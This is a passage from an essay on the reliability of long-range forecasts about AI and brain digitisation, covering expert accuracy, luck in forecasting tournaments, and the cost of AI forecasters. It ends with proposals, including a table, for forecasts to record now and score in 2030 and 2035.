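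Evidence on longer forecasts is thin. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that experts' accuracy in his earlier research had declined towards chance by about five years out. Tetlock and his colleagues later reported a Brier score of 0.07 for experts predicting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead. A score that low doesn't by itself show skill, because if an event happens in 8% of cases, someone who knows only that rate and always forecasts 8% will also score about 0.07. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the same research as showing that experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. So experts seem to have some long-range skill at forecasting things that change slowly, but whether they have it for AI is unknown.

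How a researcher selects forecasters also matters. Sempere notes that his group expected more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the institute's tournament did, even though both had good short-term records. Luck has a large effect on who counts as good. A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions, and only two of the top ten forecasters in spring 2026 were in the top ten partway through the summer contest.

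AI forecasters could at least make large tests affordable. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a five-minute forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and at that price 240 conditional forecasts would cost under $2,000. Two AI systems put the chance at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, particularly if the AI systems learned from similar material. The same systems gave 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, verified by monitoring data centres. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for them and disregarded their forecasts. He may be right, but AI forecasts are of little use if people accept only those that match their own views.

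### What to record now

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Several bets on brains and AI also resolve in 2030 or 2035, including Helm-Burger's market on digitising a human brain. Forecasters could learn much more from the outcomes if they recorded a few more numbers in advance.

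| Record in 2026 | Check in 2030 | Check in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of digitising a human brain by 2035, given slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Compare the new forecast with the old one for the scenario that occurred | Score both forecasts |
| Chance of a complete mouse connectome by 2033, with and without nearly automatic proofreading by 2030 | Repeat the forecast once the state of proofreading is known | Score both forecasts |
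| Cost of mapping one neuron in 2030 | Compare with the old trend and with the $1 projection | Repeat for a 2035 forecast made in 2030 |
| Chance of an upload within five years of AGI, for AGI in several different years | Repeat with the same people if AGI has arrived | Score it if AGI arrived by 2030 |

The first row could use the economists' three scenarios, since they already have written definitions for 2030. The cost of mapping a neuron is the easiest to grade. If it keeps halving about every five years, it will be about $44 in 2030, so the difference from the projected $1 should be obvious.

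Prices alone would be a poor record of what traders believe, because the long wait and thin trading can distort them. Traders should also state the probabilities they actually believe, so that later readers can tell whether an error came from those beliefs or from the way the market worked. Organisers need to record each question's exact wording, its date and who took part, and ask the same people the same questions again later. They should also record what simple rules would predict, such as assuming no change or extending the current trend, because a forecaster who can't beat those rules in 2030 has given little reason to trust her forecasts for 2100.
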